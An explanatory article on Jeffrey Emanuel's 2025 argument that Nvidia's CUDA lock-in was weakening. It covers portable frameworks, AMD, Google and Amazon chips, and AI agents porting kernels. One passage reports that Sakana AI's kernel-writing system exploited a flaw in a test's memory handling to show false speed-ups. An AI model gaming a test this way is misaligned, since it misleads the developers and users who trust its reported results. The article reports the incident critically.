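# Jeffrey Emanuel's argument that Nvidia's CUDA software advantage was eroding

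## CUDA and Emanuel's case that its hold was weakening

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. It consists of a programming language, compilers, libraries and debugging tools, all of which run only on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia announced it in November 2006 so that scientists could use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips built to draw video games, for general calculation. AI developers came to depend on it during the 2010s, and many investors see it as a main reason Nvidia can sell its chips for several times what they cost to make. The graphics-industry analyst Peddie (2026) repeats Nvidia's own count of CUDA users in *CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers* and puts the number of libraries above 1,000.

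In January 2025 Jeffrey Emanuel, a programmer who had spent about ten years as an analyst at hedge funds, published a 12,000-word essay called "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock". (To short a stock is to bet that its price will fall.) He thought Nvidia's shares were too expensive, partly because he believed CUDA was losing its hold. He argued that developers were moving to software that works on chips from many makers, and that language models would soon be able to rewrite the remaining CUDA code for other chips.

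### From a model's code to the chip

A GPU gets its speed from doing the same simple operation many times at once. A kernel is a small program that runs one such operation on the chip. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide* defines it as a function that N threads each execute once, in parallel. To add two lists of a million numbers, for example, a programmer writes a function that adds a single pair and launches it with a million threads, each of which looks up its own pair. The host computer copies the lists into the GPU's memory, starts the kernel and copies the answer back.

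Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model, is hard to do fast because the chip can multiply numbers much more quickly than it can fetch them from memory. The kernel's programmer must decide which blocks of the matrices to keep in the small, fast memory beside the processors, how to share them among threads, and when to fetch the next ones. The best choices depend on the chip, so a kernel tuned for one chip may give correct answers on another but run slowly.

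Few AI researchers write kernels. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, where the line that multiplies two matrices doesn't refer to any chip maker. To run that line on an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch usually uses a kernel from a library that Nvidia's engineers have tuned, such as cuBLAS for linear algebra or cuDNN for neural networks. If no library has a kernel for the operation, someone writes one in CUDA's version of C++. A compiler, which turns higher-level code into instructions for a chip, translates the kernel into PTX, an intermediate language for Nvidia's GPUs. The driver then turns the PTX into machine code for the specific GPU and sends it to the GPU. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* compares the driver to an operating system for the GPU.

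So the dependence on Nvidia comes from the libraries and hand-written kernels beneath the framework. A model written in plain PyTorch contains no Nvidia-specific code, but it will run slowly on any chip that lacks equally good kernels. A team that has written its own CUDA kernels must rewrite them before it can switch at all. Peddie makes the same distinction when he warns technology managers that switching costs rise for teams that write directly to CUDA.

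The lower layers are also mostly closed. *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) lists the compiler, the driver library and the mathematics libraries as proprietary, and the GPU's machine code as undocumented. The paper describes a replacement for this software that one engineer built for a single model of Nvidia computer, using AI coding agents (language models that write, run and correct code over many steps). The replacement still drives an Nvidia chip, and opening up Nvidia's software does not give customers the fast kernels they would need to switch to another company's chip.

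In Modular's *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3*, Chris Lattner of Modular, which sells a competing software stack, explains how frameworks that anyone can use came to depend on Nvidia's libraries. By his account, Nvidia kept its GPUs compatible from one generation to the next, so people could learn CUDA on a cheap gaming card and later run the same code in a data centre. When Google released the framework TensorFlow in 2015 and Meta released PyTorch in 2016, Nvidia did the work of making both run fast on its chips. Google and Meta let it because their best engineers had other priorities. More users then led to more libraries, which attracted more users. Rival chip makers had to copy a collection of software that kept growing.

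The result is lock-in, where the cost of leaving a supplier keeps customers in place even when a rival is cheaper. Investors call the supplier's advantage a "moat".

### The software argument

Emanuel began by estimating that GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's nearest competitor, cost about half as much as Nvidia's for the same theoretical speed. Yet Nvidia's gross margin was about 75%, and more than 90% on its best data-centre products. He put the average margin on memory chips, a market dominated by three firms, at around 20%.

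Emanuel attributed Nvidia's lead mostly to software. Its drivers for Linux, the operating system of most data centres, were reliable, while AMD's were notoriously bad. CUDA had become the standard, so the most skilled GPU programmers "think" in it. Outside software, Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli firm Mellanox had given it the best interconnect, the links that let thousands of GPUs work together to train a model. Nvidia also reinvested its outsized profits in research, which kept it ahead in all these areas.

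Emanuel then argued that Nvidia's software advantage was weakening, starting with drivers. George Hotz, a well-known hacker whose company sells AI computers, had announced on 15 January 2025 that he was one piece away from a complete software stack for AMD's GPUs, written without AMD's help in about 12,000 lines. Emanuel thought it would probably work within a couple of months, but he treated it as minor compared with the arguments that followed.

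The first main cause Emanuel gave was the rise of frameworks and compilers that can target several platforms besides CUDA. He named Apple's MLX, Google's JAX, and OpenAI's Triton, a Python-like language and compiler for writing kernels. A developer writes the program once, at a higher level, and the compiler produces fast code for whichever chip is available.

These three work at different levels of the stack. JAX and MLX are frameworks that replace PyTorch. Triton replaces CUDA C++ for people who write their own kernels, so it bears more directly on the layer where the dependence on Nvidia arises. Emanuel's point about MLX was also narrower than his general claim. MLX showed that a framework much like PyTorch could run efficiently on Apple's chips, but a program can do that without being portable to other makers' chips.

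Emanuel expected AI programmers to move away from CUDA as earlier programmers had moved away from assembly language, the notation closest to a processor's own instructions. In the 1980s, programmers wrote best-selling software such as WordStar and VisiCalc in hand-tuned assembly, and he guessed that the same program in C would have run at about half the speed. But each new processor could mean rewriting that code, while compilers kept improving. Eventually the convenience of high-level languages outweighed the speed that hand-tuning could still add. He thought the move from CUDA was especially likely because it would also free customers from paying Nvidia's margin, which he called the "CUDA tax".

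The analogy is imperfect because a company that runs one model on thousands of chips pays for every lost percentage point of speed, which the buyer of a word processor never did. Contrary to Emanuel's expectation, Modular says that companies wrote more code specifically for CUDA as the cost of generative AI soared, because small gains in efficiency saved them a great deal of money. Lattner's example is FlashAttention-3, a set of kernels that made language models much cheaper to run but worked only on Nvidia's Hopper generation of GPUs. His view that Nvidia's hold was strengthening deserves some weight because his firm would profit if customers left CUDA.

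Emanuel's second main cause concerned existing CUDA code. He suggested that CUDA might survive as a kind of specification language. Programmers who know it well would keep using it to describe parallel algorithms, and a language model would port their code to run fast on other chips, such as those from the start-up Cerebras, Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPU. The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* later named coding agents as one of the first credible threats to CUDA.

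Emanuel argued that Nvidia's margins gave other companies a reason to seek alternatives. Amazon's chip does not have to be better than Nvidia's, as long as it is good enough and Amazon can have it made at cost. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple were also designing chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's, would make them for any customer with enough money.

Beyond software, Emanuel argued that Cerebras and another start-up, Groq, had designed chips that got around Nvidia's advantage in interconnect. He also argued that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model about 45 times more efficiently than its competitors, which suggested that the industry needed far fewer chips than it was buying.

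### What he predicted, and how firmly

Emanuel gave a timeframe for only one of his two main claims about software, the one about language models. He wrote that porting of this kind was "probably already well within reach" of o3, OpenAI's newest model, which was still unreleased. He added that it would surely be possible in general "within a year or two", which puts the deadline between January 2026 and January 2027. He gave no example of a port that any model had done, and based the prediction on his daily use of other models for programming, mostly in Python.

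Emanuel was less definite about frameworks. He believed the shift away from hand-tuned code would happen but didn't say when. He was also more cautious about language models in his closing summary, writing that they "could" port CUDA code to any hardware and "potentially" remove one of Nvidia's strongest forms of lock-in.

Emanuel drew a conclusion about Nvidia's share price but did not forecast its market share or sales. The shares traded at roughly 20 times the sales that analysts expected for 2025. At that price, he thought, even a slight disappointment would hurt the shares, such as sales growth of 85% when investors had hoped for more than 100%, or a gross margin of 70% when they were used to 75%. He counted five separate threats to Nvidia, including software, and thought at least one would probably do real damage. His case against the shares therefore did not depend on the software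 argument, which was also compatible with continued growth in Nvidia's sales.

### What cheaper porting is worth

A worked example, with invented figures, shows how his two causes would act on a customer's decision. Suppose a rival chip costs 0.7 of what Nvidia's costs and reaches 0.8 of its speed. The same amount of work then costs 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875 as much, a saving of 12.5%. Against this the customer must set the yearly cost of porting. (It recurs, because models change and each generation of chips needs new tuning.) Switching pays when

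yearly chip bill × saving > yearly cost of porting.

If porting costs $10 million a year, the customer's chip bill must exceed $10 million ÷ 0.125 = $80 million for switching to save money. If porting costs $1 million, the bill must exceed $8 million. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds, with the rival's price still at 0.7.

| Rival's speed (Nvidia = 1) | Saving on the same work | Break-even bill if porting costs $10m | Break-even bill if porting costs $1m |
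|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.2% | $45m | $4.5m |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | $80m | $8m |
| 0.75 | 6.7% | $150m | $15m |
| 0.7 | none | never pays | never pays |

Language models that can port code lower the yearly cost of porting, which moves a customer from the third column to the fourth. Frameworks lower the same cost for new programs, since a developer who writes for several chips from the start has little left to port. But frameworks also affect speed, because code on the rival chip runs only as fast as the compiler can make it. In this example, a fall in speed from 0.8 to 0.7 eliminates the saving, however low porting costs fall.

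Cheaper porting changes the decision most clearly for buyers who spend tens of millions of dollars on chips, though Emanuel was thinking mainly of giant customers. A company that spends $10 billion a year would save $1.25 billion if its code ran at 0.8 of Nvidia's speed on other chips, so a $10 million porting bill could never have kept it with Nvidia. If it stays, it must have other reasons. Its own code may cost far more to port, it may not reach 0.8 of the speed, or it may be unable to get enough of the other chips.

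Nvidia can also respond by cutting its price. After a 12.5% cut, the rival's chip would offer 80% of the speed for 80% of Nvidia's new price, so nobody would gain by switching. A gross margin of 75% would fall to about 71%. Weaker lock-in might therefore reduce Nvidia's margins without reducing its market share.

### Reception

Emanuel wrote the essay in one long sitting that began on Friday 24 January 2025. He described how it spread to the financial news site MarketWatch, and a forum post titled *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened* reproduces the article. On Saturday morning, 35 people were reading the essay. By that night, after the investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant had shared it with their millions of followers, 1,500 people were reading it at once, with more in San Jose, close to Nvidia's headquarters, than in any other city.

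The programmer and blogger Simon Willison recommended Emanuel's essay on 27 January, calling it "excellent" in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* (Willison, 2025). He highlighted its argument that MLX, Triton and JAX were undermining CUDA by making it easier to target several kinds of chip, and that language models were becoming capable enough to "help port things". His claim about language models is milder than Emanuel's, because Emanuel imagined a model that would do all the porting itself.

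On the same day, Nvidia's shares opened about 12.5% down and kept falling. By the close, the company had lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Some people online attributed the drop to the essay. Emanuel suggested that Nvidia employees had read it over the weekend and sold shares they had held for years, a theory that MarketWatch found plausible but hard to prove.

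Even if Emanuel's essay contributed to the fall in Nvidia's share price that Monday, the fall is not evidence about CUDA. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, which the essay also covered at length, so nobody can separate the essay's effect from that of the DeepSeek news. Willison had picked out the argument about CUDA, but MarketWatch's summary of Emanuel's case covered training data, rival hardware, AMD's drivers and DeepSeek, and did not mention CUDA. Emanuel told the site that he was finally convinced when he realised that every one of Nvidia's biggest customers was making its own chips. He said that he had never held a short position in the stock.

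Emanuel has said little about CUDA since. The description of a podcast he recorded that week, Bankless' *DeepSeek R1 & The Short Case For Nvidia Stock* (2025), mentions CUDA as one of several moats and then turns to DeepSeek. In *Jeffrey Emanuel*, Shaughnessy and Pondering Durian (2025) do not include CUDA among the highlights of their interview of 31 January. Emanuel is not known to have returned to his forecast about porting.

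His argument leaves three questions in dispute. Have frameworks and compilers made AI code portable at a speed that customers will accept? Can language models port CUDA code and write new kernels well enough to replace the specialists who do it now? And does weaker lock-in reduce Nvidia's sales or margin, when its revenue for the first quarter of its 2027 financial year was 85% higher than a year before, according to the Miami Herald?

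## Whether frameworks and compilers made AI code portable

Two years before Emanuel, Patel (2023) made much the same argument that frameworks and compilers would free AI code from Nvidia. In *How Nvidia’s CUDA Monopoly In Machine Learning Is Breaking*, written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, he expected CUDA to lose its place as the default software for machine learning because a new version of PyTorch and OpenAI's Triton would let the same model run on chips from many makers.

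Since most AI developers write PyTorch rather than CUDA, a compiler that turned their models into fast code for any chip would let them choose chips on price. The dispute is mostly about how fast a model runs on another chip and how much work that speed takes.

### How one program reaches several chips

PyTorch originally ran each operation as soon as it reached that line of the program. Every operation read its inputs from memory and wrote its result back, even when the next operation used that result immediately. Patel illustrates the slowdown with BERT, a 2018 language model. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of its arithmetic but only 61% of its running time. Simple operations that spent most of their time waiting for memory took up the rest.

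The remedy is to fuse several operations into one kernel, so that the data makes a single trip. Engineers used to write fused kernels by hand in CUDA, and PyTorch grew to more than 2,000 operators as it absorbed the common ones. Nvidia's chips soon had a fast version of each. A rival chip maker that wanted full PyTorch support had to write its own versions.

PyTorch 2.0, released in 2023, added a compiler that fuses operations. It records a model's operations as a graph, rewrites them using a set of about 250 basic operations and then a set of about 50, and decides which to fuse. A rival chipmaker therefore has far fewer operations to support. For GPUs, the compiler writes the fused kernels in Triton.

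A CUDA programmer specifies what each thread does, while a Triton programmer specifies operations on whole blocks of data, such as multiplying a block of one matrix by a block of another and adding the result to a running total. The Triton compiler divides the work among threads and determines what to keep in the chip's small, fast memory. It then translates the kernel into LLVM's intermediate language, a common format from which existing tools can generate code for many processors. The output is PTX for Nvidia GPUs and AMD's machine code for AMD GPUs. Neither route needs Nvidia's closed libraries, such as cuBLAS.

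Google's framework, JAX, uses a different compiler, XLA, to run on Google's TPU chips. JAX runs a Python function once with placeholder inputs to record its operations, then passes the resulting graph to XLA, which fuses operations, arranges the data in memory and generates code for the TPU. Google builds its own leading models this way, so AI at the largest scale does not require CUDA. But Google designs the chip, the compiler and the framework, and few other companies could do the same.

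### Why each chip still needs tuning

A Triton kernel runs on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, but its author still has to choose the block size and the number of threads per block. Nvidia's GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre GPUs up to the MI355X use groups of 64. A block that fits in one chip's fast memory may be too big for another's. Triton can time a list of settings and keep the fastest, but someone has to supply the list. Sometimes a chip also needs a different algorithm.

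The shape of the model also matters. Suppose a chip multiplies matrices in blocks 256 columns wide. A matrix with 300 columns fills one block and only 44 columns of the next, so about 41% of the arithmetic is wasted on padding. A designer targeting that chip would have picked 256 or 512 columns.

Nvidia's own customers face the same problem with each new generation. Chris Lattner, whose firm Modular sells an alternative to CUDA, points out in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 4* that code tuned for one Nvidia generation does not automatically run at full speed on the next. Some PTX instructions for the Hopper generation don't work at all on its successor, Blackwell. AMD made a bigger change in 2026, when it gave its MI455X chip a different instruction set from the MI355X.

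vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* describes how a team from AMD and the company Embedded LLM tuned MiniMax M3, a Chinese language model, to run faster on AMD's MI355X GPU. The team used vLLM, an open-source program that runs finished models for users, and the model already worked on the MI355X when they began. With 32 requests running at once, the tuning raised each GPU's output from 109 tokens (word fragments) a second to 342, about three times as many. With 128 requests, output roughly doubled.

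These figures compare AMD's chip only with itself, and Nvidia's chips also get faster at running a new model after its release, so the figures do not measure the gap between the two companies. Some of the changes, such as merging two parts of the model's calculation, might also have helped on other chips. Choosing better block sizes and reordering the work to reuse data already on the chip gave gains of 8% to 46%. Even a gain of that size can decide a purchase, as in the earlier break-even example.

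The team also found that a ported model can run but give wrong answers. On an older AMD chip, the MI300X, vLLM mishandled the chip's variant of 8-bit numbers, and the model solved only about 1% of a set of school mathematics problems. After the fix, it solved 96%. The team's final version mixes Triton kernels with kernels from AITER, AMD's own tuned library. One AITER kernel worked with the model spread over four GPUs but not over two, so the two-GPU setup used Triton instead.

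Nvidia's rivals also have to wait for new techniques. Patel, Chen and Nishball explain in *AMD 2.0* (2025) that researchers usually publish a new kernel in CUDA first. FlashAttention, a much faster way to compute the step in which a language model relates words to one another, came with CUDA code. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, got its own version several quarters later. Compilers do little to shorten this delay, because an invention like FlashAttention is a new way of organising the calculation, and no compiler had found it in ordinary PyTorch code. Lattner adds that only large organisations can afford to maintain a separate version of the code for each chip.

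### PyTorch on Google's and Amazon's chips

Emanuel's case looks stronger in October 2026 than when he wrote it. That month, Google and Amazon each released software that makes their own AI chips work as ordinary PyTorch devices.

Google had offered PyTorch on TPUs since 2020, but the old version compiled slowly, lacked PyTorch's usual line-by-line mode and made developers rewrite parts of their code. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) describes the replacement, which Google and Meta began in mid-2025. A developer changes "cuda" to "tpu" in the line that places the model on a device. The team checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, run without further changes. Some of Google's largest cloud customers already use TorchTPU in production. The team warns that changing the one word will not give peak speed, because a model's shapes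 and operations may favour GPUs.

智东西, a Chinese technology site, reported Google's own performance figures in *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). Google tested training on up to 8,000 TPUs, and the chips did up to 52% of the arithmetic they could do in theory while training a small language model. That is respectable, given that Patel had described 60% as very high for a large model on Nvidia's GPUs in 2023. Google's figures don't include the cost of the same training on Nvidia's current chips.

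Amazon's version, TorchNeuron, is less mature. It was still in private beta when AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, announced it in December 2025. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) presented it to PyTorch users on 19 October 2026, and the public beta opened a day later. According to AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?*, if Trainium has no version of an operation, the line-by-line mode sends that operation to the host computer's ordinary processor and prints a warning. The program still finishes, but each operation handled this way slows it down.

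Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA's Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026) examined TorchNeuron's August results on PyTorch's standard tests. Of roughly 154,000 results, about 69,000 were skipped tests. About 30,000 of the skips were routine, but Amazon had deliberately excluded the other 39,000, more than half of them because Trainium had no native version of an operation. Many of the tests cover features that few models use, so the share of skipped tests is not a failure rate for real models.

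PyTorch's compiler generates Triton code only for GPUs. Google and Amazon instead pass the model's graph to their own compilers. A team that moved its kernels from CUDA to Triton to avoid depending on Nvidia can run them on AMD GPUs, but not directly on a TPU or Trainium.

| Chip | What compiles a PyTorch model | What developers write their own kernels in |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | PyTorch's compiler and Triton | CUDA C++, Triton |
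| AMD GPU | PyTorch's compiler and Triton | HIP (AMD's version of CUDA C++), Triton |
| Google TPU | XLA | Pallas, Helion |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon's Neuron compiler | NKI |

Helion, a newer language from the PyTorch project, may narrow this gap, since it can target both GPUs and TPUs. For now, Frontier rates custom CUDA or Triton kernels as a significant risk for anyone moving to Trainium, and standard PyTorch models as promising. Cartesia, a voice AI company and early Trainium customer, got a standard model running with few changes, but was still writing NKI kernels for the parts where speed mattered most. Deepgram, another early customer, which transcribes speech, worked with Amazon's engineers for several months and reported that Trainium then processed about 60% more audio per dollar than its GPUs.

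Lattner's company, Modular, instead offered a single software stack for many makers' chips. Qualcomm (2026), which makes phone processors and wants to sell more to data centres, announced in June that it would buy Modular and completed the purchase in July. NAND Research's *Qualcomm Acquires Modular for its Hardware-Agnostic AI Software Layer* puts the price at about $3.9 billion in stock. The software's main attraction is that customers needn't rewrite their code for each chip, so paying that much suggests Qualcomm considers portability both valuable and scarce. Qualcomm promises to keep supporting a range of hardware, but its rivals may still hesitate to depend on a competitor's software.

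### Higher-level code that stays on Nvidia

Some developments that people took as signs of CUDA's decline kept developers on Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek disclosed in its technical papers that it had written some code in PTX, which runs only on Nvidia's GPUs. Its engineers wanted finer control of the chip than CUDA C++ gave them, but a number of commentators concluded that the company had found a way around CUDA. Lattner calls PTX "even more locked to NVIDIA than CUDA". DeepSeek's finished models, however, also run on AMD's chips.

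Apple's MLX, one of the frameworks Emanuel named, gained support for CUDA in 2025. A developer can now write a model on a Mac and run it on Nvidia's GPUs. That makes MLX code more portable, as he predicted, but the added hardware is Nvidia's, and the change doesn't help existing CUDA programs run on Apple's chips.

Nvidia has also begun to offer the convenience that drew people to Triton. Patel and colleagues reported in April 2025 that Nvidia had a Python interface at every level of its software, while AMD did not. In December 2025 Nvidia added CUDA Tile, which lets programmers describe operations on blocks of data and leave the threads to the compiler, much as they do in Triton. CUDA Tile kernels are easier to write and should carry over more easily to Nvidia's next generation of chips, but they run only on Nvidia chips.

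CUDA Tile weakens Emanuel's comparison with assembly language. Programmers who moved from assembly to C gained portability because many companies wrote C compilers for many processors. AI programmers who move to a higher-level language may gain no portability if Nvidia owns that language.

### AMD as the measured case

AMD's GPUs are the best test of how portable AI code has become, because they resemble Nvidia's and run both PyTorch and Triton. SemiAnalysis has tested them repeatedly. Its engineers report more bugs to AMD than anyone else does and have contributed fixes, so they know the software from daily use but also have some stake in its progress.

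The firm spent five months trying to run standard workloads on AMD's MI300X before it published its first results in December 2024. It sent AMD dozens of bug reports. AMD had not yet put any MI300Xs into the automatic tests that PyTorch's developers run whenever they change the code, so a change could break PyTorch on that chip without anyone noticing. The firm gave AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia. Less than two years earlier, the firm's founder, Patel, had written that PyTorch 2.0 and Triton were breaking CUDA's hold. AMD's chips could use both by December 2024, but the software was still too unreliable.

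By April 2025 the firm was more hopeful about AMD, which had added its MI300X to PyTorch's tests since the December article. On one set of PyTorch compiler tests, which vary the input size, AMD passed 77% and Nvidia more than 90%. But Patel and colleagues thought AMD underpaid its software engineers and gave them too few GPUs, less than a twentieth of Nvidia's total.

In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) raised the verdict again that July, to a "great chance of success" if AMD could solve two problems, the manufacture of its new rack of 72 GPUs and a shortage of stable machines for developing and testing software. They had seen large gains on single machines. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 responded up to 18 times faster after less than 30 days of fixes, and AMD had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on MiniMax M3.

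By then, however, the companies that serve the largest models had moved on to spreading each one across many machines. A language model first reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which depends more on memory speed. Operators save money by running the two stages on separate machines. Many recent models also consist of hundreds of sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. Spreading DeepSeek-R1's 256 experts over 64 GPUs instead of 8 reduces the number on each GPU from 32 to 4, which frees memory to serve more users at once. Nvidia reports up to 2.28 times as much output per GPU from spreading experts this way.

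AMD's software could do each of these things, but combining them sometimes failed. With one combination, DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero on school mathematics problems until AMD fixed the fault in March 2026. The model otherwise got more than 95% right. In July another setup still scored about 80% instead of 94%, but only with 64 requests running at once, and AMD had declined to prioritize a fix. Open-source software for Nvidia's chips had combined separate stages with widely spread experts since early 2024. AMD first published instructions for doing so in January 2026.

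AMD's testing had also fallen behind. The most important tests stop faulty changes from entering the code. AMD's engineers were making good progress towards 90% of CUDA's coverage of such tests in vLLM when managers took machines away from them for other uses. Another gap was in inference across many machines, where one widely used open-source system ran nightly tests with Nvidia's network card but not with AMD's.

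Better compilers would not have prevented most of these failures. Triton and PyTorch's compiler produce kernels for a single chip, while the faults that held AMD back in July 2026 arose largely where many chips exchange data. Emanuel's argument about frameworks dealt with single-chip software. AMD has come much closer to Nvidia in that area since he wrote, although its own engineers did much of the work by hand.

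### Inference and training

Some people in the industry think CUDA has already lost its advantage in inference, the running of finished models. Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a South Korean chip company that competes with Nvidia, told The Next Web that in inference CUDA "is no longer a factor". Choy has a commercial interest in that claim, but inference is easier than training to move to other chips. A company that serves a popular open model usually runs it through a program such as vLLM, so the rest of its software doesn't have to be written for a particular chip. A chip maker can also satisfy most customers by optimizing a few dozen popular models for its hardware.

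Training requires more of the software. It runs the model forwards and then backwards to work out how each parameter should change, so anyone who writes a custom kernel for Trainium must supply a second one for the backward step. Researchers also change their models constantly as they experiment, and each change may need an operation that nobody has tuned for the new chip. Google's results on thousands of TPUs show that PyTorch training can work well without Nvidia, but Google could draw on a decade of its own work on TPUs and XLA.

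Choy's claim is too broad even for inference. Nearly all the faults that Shan and colleagues found in AMD's software in 2026 were in inference, and the worst appeared in the large installations that account for most of the spending. His claim is more accurate for a well-known model that fits on one machine.

How much CUDA still matters also depends on the customer. Arpu's *The Wrong Nvidia Moat* argues that start-ups, researchers and ordinary companies are the most locked in to CUDA, because they cannot afford teams of kernel engineers, while the largest buyers can. The new PyTorch software for TPUs and Trainium should help many of those smaller customers if they use standard models. It does much less for a small company that has built its product on its own CUDA kernels and has nobody to rewrite them.

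## Whether language models can port and write the low-level code

Emanuel expected language models to port existing CUDA kernels to other chips, which frameworks don't do. By late 2026, coding agents were doing this for code that large companies run in production. People in the industry now disagree mainly about how much specialist work remains after the agents have written the code.

### Why translation is only the start

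Moving CUDA code to AMD's chips doesn't always require a language model, because HIP is so similar to CUDA C++ that rule-based tools can convert CUDA code into HIP. hipify-clang translates the code while building the program, and hipify_torch rewrites the source files beforehand. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues at Meta and AMD report in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) that most CUDA programs run on AMD's chips after this conversion with little manual effort.

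Kernels ported from Nvidia to AMD chips often run slowly. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's MI355X uses groups of 64, so a kernel written to give each group 32 items leaves half the threads idle on the MI355X. Meta fixed one such kernel, which fetches rows from tables, by packing several rows into each group, making it 16% to 24% faster.

Porting a kernel sometimes requires changing its algorithm. Meta's recommendation models, which choose the posts and adverts people see, look up users and items in enormous tables. One kernel checks that each lookup falls inside its table, and every thread that finds bad entries adds its count to a single running total. Nvidia's chips handle these additions in one cache, but AMD's MI350X has eight separate processor dies that must coordinate each addition, so the threads wait for one another. Meta's version first sums the counts within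 each block of 1,024 threads, in pairs over ten steps, and then adds one number per block to the total. This cuts the additions to the total from about a million to about a thousand. With a tenth of the entries bad, the time for the check fell from 9.0 milliseconds to 2.1.

The table lists the main differences that Zhang and colleagues had to deal with.

| | Nvidia B200 | AMD MI350X | What a fast port changes |
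|---|---|---|---|
| Threads per group | 32 | 64 | How much work each group gets |
| Many threads adding to one total | Fast | Can be over 10 times slower | Sum within each block first |
| Hardware unit that fetches data in the background | Yes | No | Fetch about 2 steps ahead instead of 4 to 7 |
| Fast memory beside the processors | 256 KB | 160 KB | Size of the blocks of data |
| Main memory | 180 GB | 288 GB | Larger batches, less recalculation |

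AMD is removing some of these differences. Its MI455X runs threads in groups of 32 and has a data-fetching unit that Shan and colleagues call almost identical to Nvidia's. CUDA code should therefore fit it better, but AMD has to rewrite the kernels it tuned for groups of 64.

### How an agent works on a kernel

A coding agent compiles the translated kernel and uses any error messages to fix the code until it compiles. Then it runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the answers, which need to agree only within a small tolerance because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Once they agree, the agent times the new version, uses a profiler to find where it spends its time, and tries changes, keeping those that make the kernel faster and still give correct answers.

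Porting suits this method unusually well because the agent can check its output against the original program's for any input. An agent writing new software often has nothing to check its work against.

### The first tests, in early 2025

KernelBench, a test that Anne Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford published in February 2025, gave models 250 pieces of PyTorch code and asked for faster kernels. There were 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and 50 complete models. The score, called fast_p, was the share of tasks on which the model's kernel gave correct answers and ran more than p times as fast as PyTorch:

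fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speed-up greater than p) ÷ (all tasks).

In KernelBench's first results, even the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks when given one attempt at each. On short sequences of operations, DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 36% to 72% when it could revise its code after seeing compiler errors and timings. These scores are long out of date. By October 2026, Meta's agents were succeeding on more than 80% of the dozens of production kernels they tried to speed up, although that figure doesn't use KernelBench's measure.

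The early scores count against part of Emanuel's forecast, his view in January 2025 that porting was probably within reach of o3. KernelBench tested o3's predecessor, OpenAI's o1, on writing kernels for Nvidia's own chips, for which examples are most plentiful. A model that usually failed at that task was unlikely to port CUDA code reliably to less familiar hardware.

Also in February 2025, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" and said it produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Programmers outside the company soon found that some of the speed-ups were false. The system had exploited a flaw in the test's memory handling that let some kernels pass without having their answers properly checked. Sakana acknowledged the error. Agents have since produced large speed-ups that hold up in production, but developers still have to guard against agents exploiting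 flaws in the tests.

### D-Matrix and Anthropic

In 2026 Jeremy Nixon, a former Google Brain researcher who founded the start-up Infinity, said that his team had used AI agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in about 10 hours. The Next Web relays the claim from Business Insider. Nixon saw it as proof that rivals were overcoming one of Nvidia's biggest competitive advantages. The 10-hour figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of CUDA the software replaced and how fast models ran on it.

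Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a fuller account of its own port in July, when co-founder Tom Brown told an AMD conference how the company had tried out the MI355X. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*, one engineer connected a rack of the chips to Claude and told Claude to get the machine running. *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, a Chinese account of the talk by 李, adds that Claude worked through the weekend and that by Monday the engineer had a chart showing the speed of a leading Anthropic model climbing steadily. 李 called this a complete port.

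In November, ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic made a narrower claim to investors. It said Claude Mythos Preview had cut the work of adopting AMD's MI355X from 6 to 12 months to about three days. 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports a footnote that limits the claim to prompt processing, the first stage of inference, for a single Anthropic model. The three days also excluded training and some of the performance tuning. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, gives the same scope.

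Within those limits, Claude ported or wrote nearly 100% of the kernels with little human help and reached a usable speed, though that may still be well below what the same model reaches on Nvidia's chips. The comparison with 6 to 12 months is also generous to Claude, because dozens of engineers normally take that long to adopt a new chip, and Claude did only one part of the job. But if the rest took ten times as long as Claude's part, the whole port would still take only about a month.

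Anthropic's claim is somewhat less credible because the company wanted to impress investors with Claude. But Anthropic also agreed to buy AMD chips on a very large scale, which would be strange if it expected the software to take years. According to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the companies also plan to use Claude over several years to speed up development of AMD's software.

### Meta's training on AMD chips

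Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence so far. Meta trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of MI350X GPUs, an air-cooled version of the MI355X. Meta's agents repair translated code that won't compile, and when a program calls a specialised CUDA library that ROCm lacks, they write the missing functions themselves.

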